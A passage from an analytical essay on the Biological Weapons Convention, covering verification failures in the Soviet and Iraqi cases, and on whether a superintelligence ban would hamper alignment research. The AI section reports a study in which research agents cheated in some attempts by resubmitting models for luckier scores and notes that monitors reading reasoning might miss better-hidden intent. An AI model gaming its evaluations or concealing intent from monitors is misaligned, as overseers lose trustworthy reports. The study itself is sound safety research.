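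Davis thinks the doubts about usefulness were wrong. He says the American military had accepted seven agents for use by 1969 and could produce 650 tons a month. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* likewise says that Nixon ended the programme just as it had "finally reached fruition". The 1969 report describes a more modest capability, with eight aircraft spray devices in stock and no missiles able to deliver the agents. These accounts are compatible, because a country may be able to make large amounts of an agent but have few ways to use it. Davis also says that Nixon's announcement gave people the impression that such weapons did not work. This matters more for the argument, because officials who believed it would have worried less about anyone's biological weapons, including those of a country that had signed nothing.

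The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group considered separately whether to support the British draft treaty. Its arguments against doing so included the lack of on-site verification and the United States' inability to detect violations on its own. The officials who prepared the decision therefore knew that compliance could not be reliably verified. They also feared that accepting one unverifiable promise would make it harder to refuse others.

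In favour of the treaty, the report argued that if the United States was going to confine itself to research anyway, its security would be "no more endangered" with the treaty than without it. The report attributed the danger to that earlier choice, warning that limiting research to defence could lose expertise and would increase the risk of technological surprise. On this reasoning, nearly all the risk came from the renunciation, and the treaty added a constraint on other countries that might or might not work.

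The Council itself seems to have spent more of its time on chemical weapons, which were the focus of the meeting according to the summary of the minutes in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. It also spent some time on tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. A week later the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to replace the term "chemical and biological warfare" with two others, the Chemical Warfare Program and the Biological Research Program. The biological program's name left out the word "warfare", although the Soviet threat that the research was meant to meet had not changed.

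Whatever their views on the weapons, the agencies agreed that the United States should put more emphasis on defence and needed better intelligence on other countries. A year after the renunciation, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported that useful intelligence on Soviet production, weapons and stocks was still "nonexistent", and that giving up the American weapons made collecting it more important.

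This is the reverse of the attitude Davis describes, at least on paper. But intelligence remained poor for the rest of the decade, so the agencies did not achieve what they had agreed was necessary. The 1969 orders were easier to neglect than the assurances Kennedy gave in 1963 to senators whose votes he needed, because the orders went from one part of the executive branch to another.

### Spending after the signing

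The best budget evidence for Davis comes from the year in which governments signed the treaty. For fiscal 1972, the Army planned to spend $16.5 million on defence, the study of enemy capabilities and testing, and nothing on weapons. For fiscal 1973, which began less than three months after the signing, the Army history records $11.8 million in one passage and $10.2 million for research and testing in another. The programme was already purely defensive, and it shrank by between 28 and 38 per cent.

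The real gap may be smaller, because the $16.5 million was only proposed in 1970 and the Army may have received less. The Army was also still carrying out the 1969 decision. In 1970, officials had concluded that the defensive programme no longer needed the main biological laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. On 1 April 1972, nine days before the signing, the Army put Fort Detrick under its Surgeon General and moved the work on physical protection elsewhere. The staff who worked on crop disease moved to the Department of Agriculture, which paid for them to continue their defensive research.

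The timing of the whole decline also counts against the treaty as its main cause. Funding fell by $26.2 million between fiscal 1966 and fiscal 1973. About 27 per cent of that fall came before the renunciation, 55 per cent between then and the plan for fiscal 1972, and 18 per cent afterwards. These shares are approximate because the documents do not all count the same things. The 1969 report, for example, included the stockpile and a pilot plant in the programme's annual cost of $36.4 million.

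However, the dates don't fully separate the causes. Britain had proposed its draft treaty four months before Nixon's announcement, and his decision included support for it. If the hope of a treaty made the renunciation more attractive, the treaty was partly to blame for cuts that came before it. The 1969 report suggests that the renunciation mostly led to support for the treaty, rather than the reverse. It argued that if the United States gave up its weapons, it would be in its interest to get others to promise the same.

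US defensive research funding rose around the time the treaty came into force in March 1975, when a lulling effect should have been strongest. It went from $10.2 million in fiscal 1973 to $14.4 million in fiscal 1976, an increase of about 10 per cent after adjusting for inflation of about 28 per cent. Funding in 1976 was still about 36 per cent below the 1972 plan in real terms. The Army was no longer cutting, but it had settled for a smaller programme than the one it had proposed soon after the renunciation.

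### Staff, detectors and vaccines in 1977

The staffing figures in the US Army history are more worrying than the funding figures. In 1977 the Army's medical institute at Fort Detrick had about 461 people working on vaccines, diagnosis and treatment. About forty people worked on physical defence, which included detectors, protective equipment and decontamination. At Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, seven analysts assessed how vulnerable the United States and its forces were to biological attack.

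Those seven worked from the available intelligence reports, laboratory research and the results of earlier tests. American intelligence agencies also had their own staff following the subject. But the Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people at its height, by Davis's count, and its cover stories were good enough to require close study.

Staffing figures also support his account of experts gradually leaving. When the Army reorganised in 1962, it created a headquarters office of 70 people under its chief chemical officer. By 1977 the office had about ten. But it also covered chemical weapons, so the treaty cannot account for all of the loss, and the history does not record how many people left before 1972.

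Work on equipment had made some progress since 1969. The Army expected to complete final tests of a biological detection and warning system for troops in the field in 1980, and to begin production in 1981. Research on detecting a cloud of microbes from a distance was still theoretical, with no experiments done. A four-year project on decontaminating people and equipment was about to start. The armed forces depended on a single organisation to mass-produce vaccines, Merrill National Laboratories, described in the history as the only national resource of any size.

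The medical programme took about $9.2 million, or about 65 per cent, of the $14.1 million for fiscal 1977. This left less than $5 million for detectors, masks, decontamination and threat assessment.

The history also describes a stigma that budgets do not show. Its preface says biological warfare was in such disgrace that "any association with the program is anathema". A ban could plausibly create this stigma by making even permitted work look suspect, and so drive away good scientists. But the stigma was much older than the treaty. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, called biological warfare "dirty business" in 1942, when he proposed the American programme to President Roosevelt. By 1977 the Army also faced awkward questions about the bacteria it had released in American cities.

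The preface also warns that genetic engineering might make biological weapons controllable enough to be useful in a major war, which is close to what Ovchinnikov had been telling the Soviet leadership. Its writers were defending a small and unpopular programme before Congress, so they had reason to stress the threat. Even so, the warning shows that the Army had not become complacent, although it could not persuade others to pay for much more.

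### Nuclear blindness, and a comparison with chemical weapons

Davis himself offers another explanation for the neglect, "nuclear blindness". He argues that officials judged weapons by the size of the explosion, and that once missiles could carry nuclear warheads between continents, they found it hard to take biological weapons seriously. The British official who dismissed the biological threat as nebulous in 1979 may have thought this way. If so, he could have discounted the threat without believing that Moscow was obeying the BWC, because he would have thought a violation made little difference.

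This view had some merit, because fear of nuclear retaliation might well deter a government from openly attacking an enemy's cities with germs. But it is much less likely to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. A Pentagon committee concluded in 1948 that biological weapons were well suited to sabotage and that the United States was particularly vulnerable to it. The subway test of 1966 supported that conclusion. Reliance on nuclear deterrence left this vulnerability in place, with or without a treaty.

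Chemical weapons offer a comparison, because no treaty banned possessing them in 1970. The United States still had thousands of tons, and American officials knew that the Soviet Union had nerve agents. If a ban was what made governments careless, defences against chemical attack should have been in much better condition.

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group rated the US armed forces' chemical defences in 1970 as "marginal at best". Troops lacked automatic alarms and had too little protective clothing. Warships could not operate effectively in a toxic environment, and the Navy lacked the money to fully evaluate a protective system designed in 1965. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to spend $1.137 billion over eight years, or about $142 million a year, to correct such weaknesses. For fiscal 1972 the services proposed $14.6 million of defensive equipment, about a tenth of that annual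 amount.

Funding for research on the two kinds of defence also rose at similar rates. Chemical defence research rose from $15.7 million in fiscal 1970 to a planned $22.0 million in fiscal 1972, an increase of 40 per cent. The biological defence lines in the table rose by 30 per cent. Chemical work received more than twice as much as biological work in both years, so the renunciation did little at first to widen the existing gap.

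This comparison is limited because it stops in 1972, before the treaty could have had much effect. The two problems also overlapped, since the same masks could protect the lungs against gas and germs. But the comparison does show that the Pentagon was capable of neglecting a threat from weapons that it knew were real and lawful to own. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, the Soviet armed forces' training and protection against chemical attack exceeded those of the United States and its allies in 1969, when both sides could still lawfully own chemical weapons.

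### What would have differed without the treaty

If the negotiations in Geneva had failed, the United States would almost certainly still have closed its weapons plants, because Nixon had already decided to. The Vietnam War would still have used up money. The Army would still have had no detector and no broad protection against several diseases at once, and its leaders would have gone on relying on nuclear weapons. Most of the decline in American spending can therefore be explained without the treaty. The treaty might explain the final cut of 1972–73 and the weakness of the recovery, but both have other plausible causes.

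The treaty may have done more harm to intelligence, because reporting a Soviet anthrax factory now meant accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, and Wallop thought democratic leaders avoid making such accusations. But American intelligence on the Soviet programme was already thin before 1972, when there was no treaty to break, so the treaty did not create the ignorance, though it could have discouraged people from looking harder.

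American budgets also don't show what happened in Britain. Davis's claim about closed intelligence desks and transferred experts covers the West in general, and he may have been right about Britain even if the American programme followed a different course. His testimony is good evidence that specialists felt isolated, but weaker evidence about the cause, because he blames the renunciation, the treaty and nuclear blindness together and doesn't try to measure their separate effects.

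Years of neglected defences could have led to deaths in the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to Davis, Iraq had filled and deployed biological weapons by the end of 1990, so American and British troops needed vaccines and detectors. Under the Army's 1977 schedule, its detector should have been in production for nine years by then. If troops lacked detectors or enough vaccine, that would not by itself show that the BWC was to blame, since the treaty permits both. The Army had tried and failed to solve the problem of detection before the treaty existed, and vaccine production depended on one organisation in 1977. By the time Iraq deployed its weapons, the American government had also spent ten years accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, so trust in the treaty is a poor explanation for anything Washington failed to buy during that decade.

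## Whether inspections would have ended the false assurance

In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC but failed to convince many other governments. Much of its evidence was secret, and the treaty provided no neutral inspectors to confirm or reject the charge. Inspectors might have ended the false assurance by finding the Soviet programme, or strengthened it by visiting only a few laboratories that did no weapons work. Foreign experts visited some Soviet, Russian and Iraqi laboratories in the 1990s, and their experience partly supports both predictions.

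### The "yellow rain" charges

On 13 September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said in Berlin that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Cambodia with mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds) and had used them itself in Afghanistan. If he was right, the Soviet Union was violating the BWC. Tucker (2001) reviews the public evidence in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*. Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing an oily yellow liquid, after which people vomited, blistered and bled. By the end of 1981 there were reports of 260 such attacks in Laos, with at least 6,500 deaths. Defectors said Soviet advisers had helped handle chemical weapons, and laboratories found mycotoxins on leaves with yellow spots.

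Much of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of a Hmong army that the CIA had supported. When American army doctors interviewed 31 refugees in 1979, more than half described symptoms that no known chemical weapon would cause. A government toxicologist suggested mycotoxins only in July 1981, two months before Haig's speech, because they seemed to match the symptoms. Critics asked why an army would use mycotoxins when nerve gas was cheaper and more lethal.

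A group of academic scientists, including Matthew Meselson, then argued that the toxins occurred naturally in the region and that the yellow spots were the faeces of honeybees, which swarms sometimes release in showers. This explains the spots better than the illnesses. The army doctors had at first suspected malaria, dengue fever or a vitamin deficiency, but some physicians in the camps disagreed. The UN General Assembly voted in December 1980 to send investigators, who could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. By 2001 the United States had still not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia.

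While Haig was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of attacks that probably never happened, Biopreparat was breaking the treaty. Governments that had dismissed Haig's charge had less reason to listen to one about Biopreparat. Roberts finds the same distrust in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration could not persuade others that Iran was seeking banned weapons, or that a pharmaceutical plant the United States had bombed in Sudan was involved in making them. He adds that some governments probably found it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to punish anybody. Neutral inspectors would have removed that excuse, although the same governments might have found another.

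### The visits to Biopreparat

According to *Nuclear Blindness*, a joint British and American team made the first foreign inspection of Biopreparat sites, in secret, in January 1991. The visitors were unusually well prepared because the two governments had already questioned the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, but their hosts admitted nothing. At Obolensk, a bacteria research centre near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of some laboratories. At Vector, a staff member said the institute was working on smallpox, but more senior people contradicted him. The visitors also saw chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, which their hosts said were for peaceful research.

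On the trip, the two governments' own experts saw part of what one defector had described. The visit was less useful to anyone else, because it was secret and the Soviet government could still deny everything.

Soviet experts visited American facilities in return. They then accused the United States of continuing to develop biological weapons, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The people who ran the Soviet programme had justified it by pointing to a secret American one, so they had an interest in staying suspicious, and a visit that found nothing did not reassure them.

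### The sites that stayed closed

Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and banned offensive work by decree in April. Later that year Russia, Britain and the United States reached the Trilateral Agreement, which provided for visits to non-military sites and cooperation between scientists. The two Western governments wanted to confirm that Russia was dismantling the programme and to set up lasting ways of monitoring it.

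David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who also worked in Iraq, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the agreement "failed dramatically". He blamed the Russian government, which refused inspectors access and would not fully account for the Soviet programme or the work Russia had continued. The process ended in 1996 without a finding on whether Russia was complying. NTI gives several reasons. The leaders were occupied with other issues, the visits ran into disputes, and the three governments could not agree terms for visiting military sites. Many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme were also in charge of Russia's biodefence and of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament.

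The Defence Ministry employed less than a quarter of the programme's staff, but it controlled the stockpile and the main peacetime production plants. The visitors saw research institutes and standby factories, while the military sites that had held the weapons stayed closed to them.

Closed sites limit what even excellent inspectors can establish. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a country still has a programme, and a two-in-three chance that any such programme is at a closed site. If inspectors search every open site perfectly and find nothing, the chance of a programme falls only to 40 per cent. If the country knows in advance which sites will stay closed and moves everything there, the chance stays at 50 per cent even after a perfect search of the open sites.

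Scientists had some success where diplomats had failed. From 1994 an international centre in Moscow paid former weapons biologists to do peaceful research, and American scientists joined some of the projects. This gave the Americans unprecedented access to once top-secret laboratories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology. By then 1,055 biologists were receiving grants, about 6 per cent of the scientists the centre supported. The grants typically paid $400 to $700 a month, whereas Iran had reportedly offered former weapons scientists as much as $5,000.

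Some members of Congress objected that the money might keep Russian weapons teams together. Joint research also can't settle whether a laboratory's purpose is defensive, although people who work beside its staff for months are more likely to notice something odd than visitors on a tour. In December 1998 American and Russian officers agreed in principle to exchange visits to military biodefence sites, but Western experts had still not visited the Defence Ministry's biological weapons sites when Davis wrote in 1999.

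Suspicion later hindered this cooperation. In April 2002 President Bush's administration declined to certify that Russia was obeying the BWC. According to Rissanen's *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002), this hampered the Pentagon programme that was helping to reduce the danger from Russia's old weapons complex. The evidence probably justified the refusal, but the refusal weakened one of the few ways of gathering more evidence.

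### Iraq before and after the Gulf War

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not yet a full party when it built its biological weapons. The main account of these weapons comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. By January 1991 Iraq had filled more than 180 bombs and missile warheads with anthrax spores, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin and hidden them at five sites. Saddam Hussein had authorised their use against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces, probably if his government's survival was at stake or the Americans used unconventional weapons first.

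American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was developing biological weapons but badly underestimated how much agent it had made. They thought it might have made up to 1,000 litres, but Iraq later declared 30,165 litres, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The agencies also did not know about Al Hakam, the main production plant, so the coalition never bombed it. Coalition aircraft destroyed an infant formula factory in the mistaken belief that it was an important weapons site.

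After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its banned weapons within 15 days and sent inspectors, known as UNSCOM, to oversee their destruction. On 18 April 1991 the foreign minister denied that Iraq had a biological programme. Officials had Al Hakam's production equipment decontaminated and presented the plant as a maker of biological pesticides and animal feed. Its scientists had to promise in writing, on pain of execution, not to tell the inspectors about their work. Between 1992 and 1994 Iraq expanded the plant, installing larger fermenters and building space for ones ten times the size.

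The inspectors discredited Iraq's story by examining its purchases. In early 1995 they confronted officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria in 1988 than its civilian industry could use. In August of that year, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the programme, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had produced large quantities of biological agents and filled weapons with them. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam.

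Critics of inspection can fairly say that UNSCOM needed four years to expose the main factory, even though it had far stronger powers than any treaty was likely to provide. But its inspections had a large effect before they found anything. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq had planned to keep parts of its programme after the war, but the inspections were more intrusive than Saddam had expected. In 1991 he ordered his son-in-law to destroy the stocks of biological agents secretly so that the inspectors would not find them.

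The Iraq Survey Group also judged that UN monitoring of civilian plants until late 1998 made it "complicated and risk laden" to use them for weapons. It believed that Iraq gave up the existing programme in late 1995, when the economy was desperate and discovery would have ruined its hopes of escaping sanctions. The sanctions were therefore as important as the inspectors. They were the penalty that Iklé thought arms agreements usually lacked, and inspectors working under a treaty would not automatically have had sanctions behind them.

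UNSCOM missed some things altogether. Iraq's intelligence service ran laboratories around Baghdad that no UN team knew about, and until the mid-1990s some of its scientists tested poisons on people there. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of military weapons work at these laboratories but could not establish everything that had gone on.

Inspections left people more suspicious of Iraq because they showed how well it could lie. Davis reported in 1999 that UNSCOM had "no confidence" that Iraq had given up biological weapons, although by then Iraq apparently had no biological weapons programme left.

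### The wrong judgement of 2002

When UNSCOM left Iraq at the end of 1998, American agencies had no reliable evidence that Iraq had resumed production, but they assumed it would probably expand its work without inspectors there. According to the WMD Commission, this was a reasonable hypothesis that hardened into a presumption. Analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. In effect, they demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

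In 2000 American intelligence agencies began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. He was talking to a foreign intelligence service, which would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Defense Department's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his reliability, which it believed was the analysts' job. The analysts found his story technically plausible, and it fitted what they already believed.

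The agencies had earlier estimated that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they stated with "high confidence" that it did. Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball. One of them took back his story a year later. American officials had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again that July.

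The number of reports made the case look much stronger than it was. Suppose analysts start at 50 per cent and each honest, independent source is twice as likely to describe mobile factories if they exist. Four such sources would raise the estimate to 94 per cent. If three of them are worthless, the estimate should be 67 per cent, even if the fourth has supplied 100 reports, because they are all one man's testimony. If he is lying, the estimate should return to 50 per cent. A minister who reads a new report every few days may still feel that the evidence is accumulating.

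Some CIA officers already had serious doubts about Curveball when Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but nobody had told Powell. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November and found no biological weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no mobile factories either. Two captured trailers that the CIA had called probable weapons plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

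The Arms Control Association reported that the commission told President Bush the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute, pointed to a passage late in the report about two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball. One of them raised his doubts from Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003, too late to affect the decision to invade. But other analysts could see what happened to colleagues who admitted a mistake.

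This error shows that vigilance can also do harm. Claims about biological weapons were a prominent part of the case for a war that killed many tens of thousands of people. Critics of unverified bans usually want governments to be more suspicious when they cannot check, which is sound advice as long as governments stay open to evidence. Analysts who took Iraq's denials and the lack of discoveries as signs of better concealment were moving their estimate the wrong way.

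### Drafting an inspection protocol

Meanwhile, the members of the BWC had tried to add inspections to their own treaty. In 1991 they set up an expert group, VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. It began work in March 1992 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador. Formal negotiations on a protocol followed in 1995. Tóth also led most of these negotiations, and in March 2001 he presented a compromise text.

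States would have had to declare sites such as biodefence laboratories, laboratories for the most dangerous germs and certain vaccine plants. Staff from a new international organisation would have visited a random selection of them, mainly to check that the declarations were accurate. The host would have received advance notice and decided how much the visitors saw. A state could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or an unusual disease outbreak.

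Biological weapons programmes were harder to inspect than missiles or nuclear plants. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, notes that remote technology could not reveal biological weapons, and that analysing a laboratory's contents required cooperation that did not exist during the Cold War. Inspectors might also have found no large stocks or unusual buildings. The Iraq Survey Group thought that a few talented scientists with simple equipment could lay the foundations of a programme, and that Iraq could have restarted an elementary one within weeks or months. Staff can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it from a tiny sample after they leave. Inspectors would also still have found it hard to judge intent.

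### Why the United States said no

The US government rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats, and that inspections could expose the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that the government's partners knew it disliked the draft, but few had expected it to reject the negotiations as well.

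John Bolton, an under secretary of state, made the argument about false assurance in Geneva in January 2002. He opposed arrangements that were presented as strengthening the treaty but that he said would "increase the spectre of biological warfare" because they did not deal with the real problem. On this view, a country could hide its weapons work, declare a few harmless laboratories and use the inspectors' reports as proof of innocence. Other governments would then be worse off than without inspections, because they would have an official reason to stop worrying.

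The case of Iraq supports part of this argument, since inspectors were in the country while Al Hakam was expanding. But the inspectors continued to suspect Iraq. The American government was also unlikely to put too much trust in the protocol, because it had just said publicly that a clean report would mean little. The danger was greater for smaller countries that had no intelligence agencies of their own and would have relied on the reports.

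The concern about secrecy was more concrete. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American biodefence research was pushing the limits of the treaty. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of the declarations that members are asked to make each year. Inspectors might therefore have embarrassed the United States over research it considered lawful. Its refusal to accept inspections also gave other countries less reason to believe its research was defensive.

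Defenders of the protocol replied that inspectors only had to make cheating riskier, not catch every violator. Suppose a secret programme uses five declared sites for ten years. Each site has a one-in-twenty chance of a visit in any year, and one visit in five reveals something suspicious. The chance of exposure is then about 40 per cent. By Iklé's reasoning, that risk would deter a government if the penalty were more than one and a half times what it hoped to gain.

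The same ten years of visits would justify only modest reassurance. If the chance of a hidden programme was 28 per cent at the start, a clean record would reduce it to about 19 per cent. So the protocol could have been worth having as a deterrent even if governments were wrong to relax because of it. But the calculation assumes that the programme uses declared sites. A government that built an undeclared laboratory would avoid the random visits, and clean reports on its other sites would be no evidence against a hidden programme. It could still face an investigation, but only if another state suspected something and enough members supported its request for an investigation.

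Rissanen made a different case for inspection. The American government was accusing several countries of violations, and she thought an agreed way of investigating such charges would leave less room for "loose accusations". The invasion of Iraq in 2003 made this argument stronger. The United States proposed investigations that would not cover facilities and voluntary ways of clearing up suspicions. Rissanen considered these proposals inadequate because the accused country would keep control. In April 2002 the British government suggested that investigators should be able to examine facilities too, but it was unclear whether they would need the accused state's consent.

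### The treaty since then

Kiribati became the BWC's 189th member in May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*). In December 2022 the members set up a working group whose tasks include compliance and verification, the first formal body to take up verification since the protocol failed. By the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in March 2025, the group had not produced an inspection system. Members still exchange annual declarations voluntarily.

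In its April 2024 compliance report, the US State Department said, as it had since 2021, that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the BWC. Russia denies having biological weapons or doing any illegal work on them. NTI is more cautious and describes considerable uncertainty about whether Russia dismantled everything it inherited. The American judgement may well be right, given what the Soviet Union hid and which sites Russia kept closed. But other governments have to take much of it on trust, as they did with the charges about yellow rain and Iraq.

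### The checks that worked

Inspectors did best when they arrived with information that their hosts did not control. Al Hakam's managers could pass off fermenters as equipment for making animal feed, but they could not credibly explain why Iraq had imported so much growth medium. Pasechnik had similarly told British and American officials what to look for at Biopreparat. Inspectors who had to rely on declarations and guided tours would have found either programme much harder to expose. A BWC inspectorate would therefore have needed access to trade records and a way to test and use intelligence from member states.

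It also helped that UNSCOM worked in Iraq for more than seven years, long enough to compare what officials said with what Iraq had bought. The visits to Biopreparat were short, and they stopped before the three governments had agreed how to inspect the military sites.

Outsiders were persuaded by checks they could examine for themselves. The field study of the Sverdlovsk outbreak convinced many people who had doubted the American government, because the researchers published their evidence. The visits of January 1991 could not persuade outsiders in this way because they were secret. Outsiders could not examine Curveball's claims either, and even the American agencies that relied on him could not question him freely.

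Inspectors can also limit false assurance by reporting which places they have not seen. A report that Biopreparat's open laboratories looked peaceful would have been misleading unless it added that nobody had been allowed into those run by the Defence Ministry.

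## Whether a superintelligence ban would shrink safety research

The BWC let vaccine laboratories continue their work, but a ban on superintelligence would stop or restrict some of the companies that now do alignment research. Critics of a ban argue that this research would lose funding, because AI companies pay for much of it, and would lack suitable models to study, because researchers need the strongest ones for their experiments. Some of the work might become illegal, since a method that makes a model more obedient can also make it more capable. Once the danger seemed to be over, few people would feel any urgency about preparing for it.

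Of these effects, only the loss of urgency is a form of false assurance. The others could occur even if inspectors checked every laboratory and everyone still saw the problem as urgent, so better verification would not prevent them.

### The argument in 2023 and since

Opponents of pausing AI made most of this argument in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt. They argued that alignment researchers learn by trying an idea on a real system, seeing how it fails and correcting it. A pause would have limited them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and weaker models. Before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, which the opponents thought had achieved very little. They also expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it made AI more capable, and to slow it as drug regulators slow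 medicine.

One of their examples was a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method made language models better behaved but also much more useful, so a strict ban on improving AI might have prevented it.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker now, because researchers under a ban could spend years studying models far more capable than GPT-4. But critics also have a newer argument, because AI companies have begun to use those models as researchers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether they could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the building of their successors. In its first experiment, AI agents were better than human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, according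 to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They think a shortage of people is holding alignment research back, because the field has far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

In a larger experiment in August 2026, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults of language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could then study the other agents' results before trying again.

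The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, a model that improved from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close three-quarters of its gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. This mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on only some of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

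The best methods reduced all ten faults, worked on a test the agents had never seen, and remained effective on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for proposals from six experienced human researchers. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. The humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas each agent team's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply than that they have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human participant.

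Most of the models the agents worked on were small and available for anyone to download, and the agents usually trained each model on its own outputs rather than a stronger model's. If a strong model was needed at all, it was to do the research. The main experiments all used Opus 4.8 as the researcher, so they do not show how much worse a weaker model would have done. A ban that froze AI at its present level would leave both kinds of model available, unless it also restricted what people could use them for.

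In another part of the study, which bears more directly on superintelligence, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a model could correct one far more capable than itself.

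Chen and colleagues also caution that they studied only faults for which tests already exist. The methods may not help with research whose results are hard for people to judge, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score. A monitor caught these partly by reading the agents' reasoning, which might not work on an agent trying harder to hide its intentions.

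### More time, at a slower pace

Supporters of a ban reply that alignment research mainly needs time. During a halt, researchers would not have to finish their work before the next product launch. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It includes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt that might last decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

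The August study gives this reply some support. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them. If they are right, a race would tend to widen the gap between the two, and a halt would give alignment research a chance to catch up.

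The extra time makes up for a slower pace only if the ban holds long enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a ban somebody would build superintelligence in five years, and that a ban would cut alignment research to 40 per cent of its previous pace. The ban would have to last twelve and a half years to allow the same amount of research. If it lasted twenty, researchers would complete the equivalent of eight years' work at the old pace. But if a hidden programme succeeded after eight years, they would have completed only 3.2 years' worth. Superintelligence would then arrive three years later than it would have without the ban, but people would know less about how to control it.

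A ban might also supply the people that Wen and colleagues say the field lacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. If 500 of them worked on alignment and half of those lost their jobs, fewer than 6 per cent of the other 4,500 would have to switch to alignment to replace them. The newcomers would lack experience and need funding, but many would already know how to train and test large models.

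### What the draft treaty would allow

The fifteen articles of the MIRI draft don't mention alignment research, so its legal status depends on the more general rules. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts ways of training AI outside monitored facilities and the development of better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either controlled (allowed under supervision) or prohibited. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

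The draft separately limits the number of calculations in a training run. It bans new models that need more than 10²⁴, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Further training of an existing model may use up to 10²³. Any run above 10²² needs approval and may use only techniques on an official list.

These limits would hardly affect experiments like those of August 2026. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² calculations. One similar chip would perform about 1/5,600 of that in half an hour. Even a single run that trained each of the study's 1,601 methods for half an hour would have stayed below 30 per cent of the level that requires approval.

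For small experiments, then, what matters is the content of the research. The draft does not classify most alignment projects by name, but its rules suggest roughly the following:

| Project | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing existing models for dangerous behaviour | Permitted | The treaty's technical body may itself require such tests |
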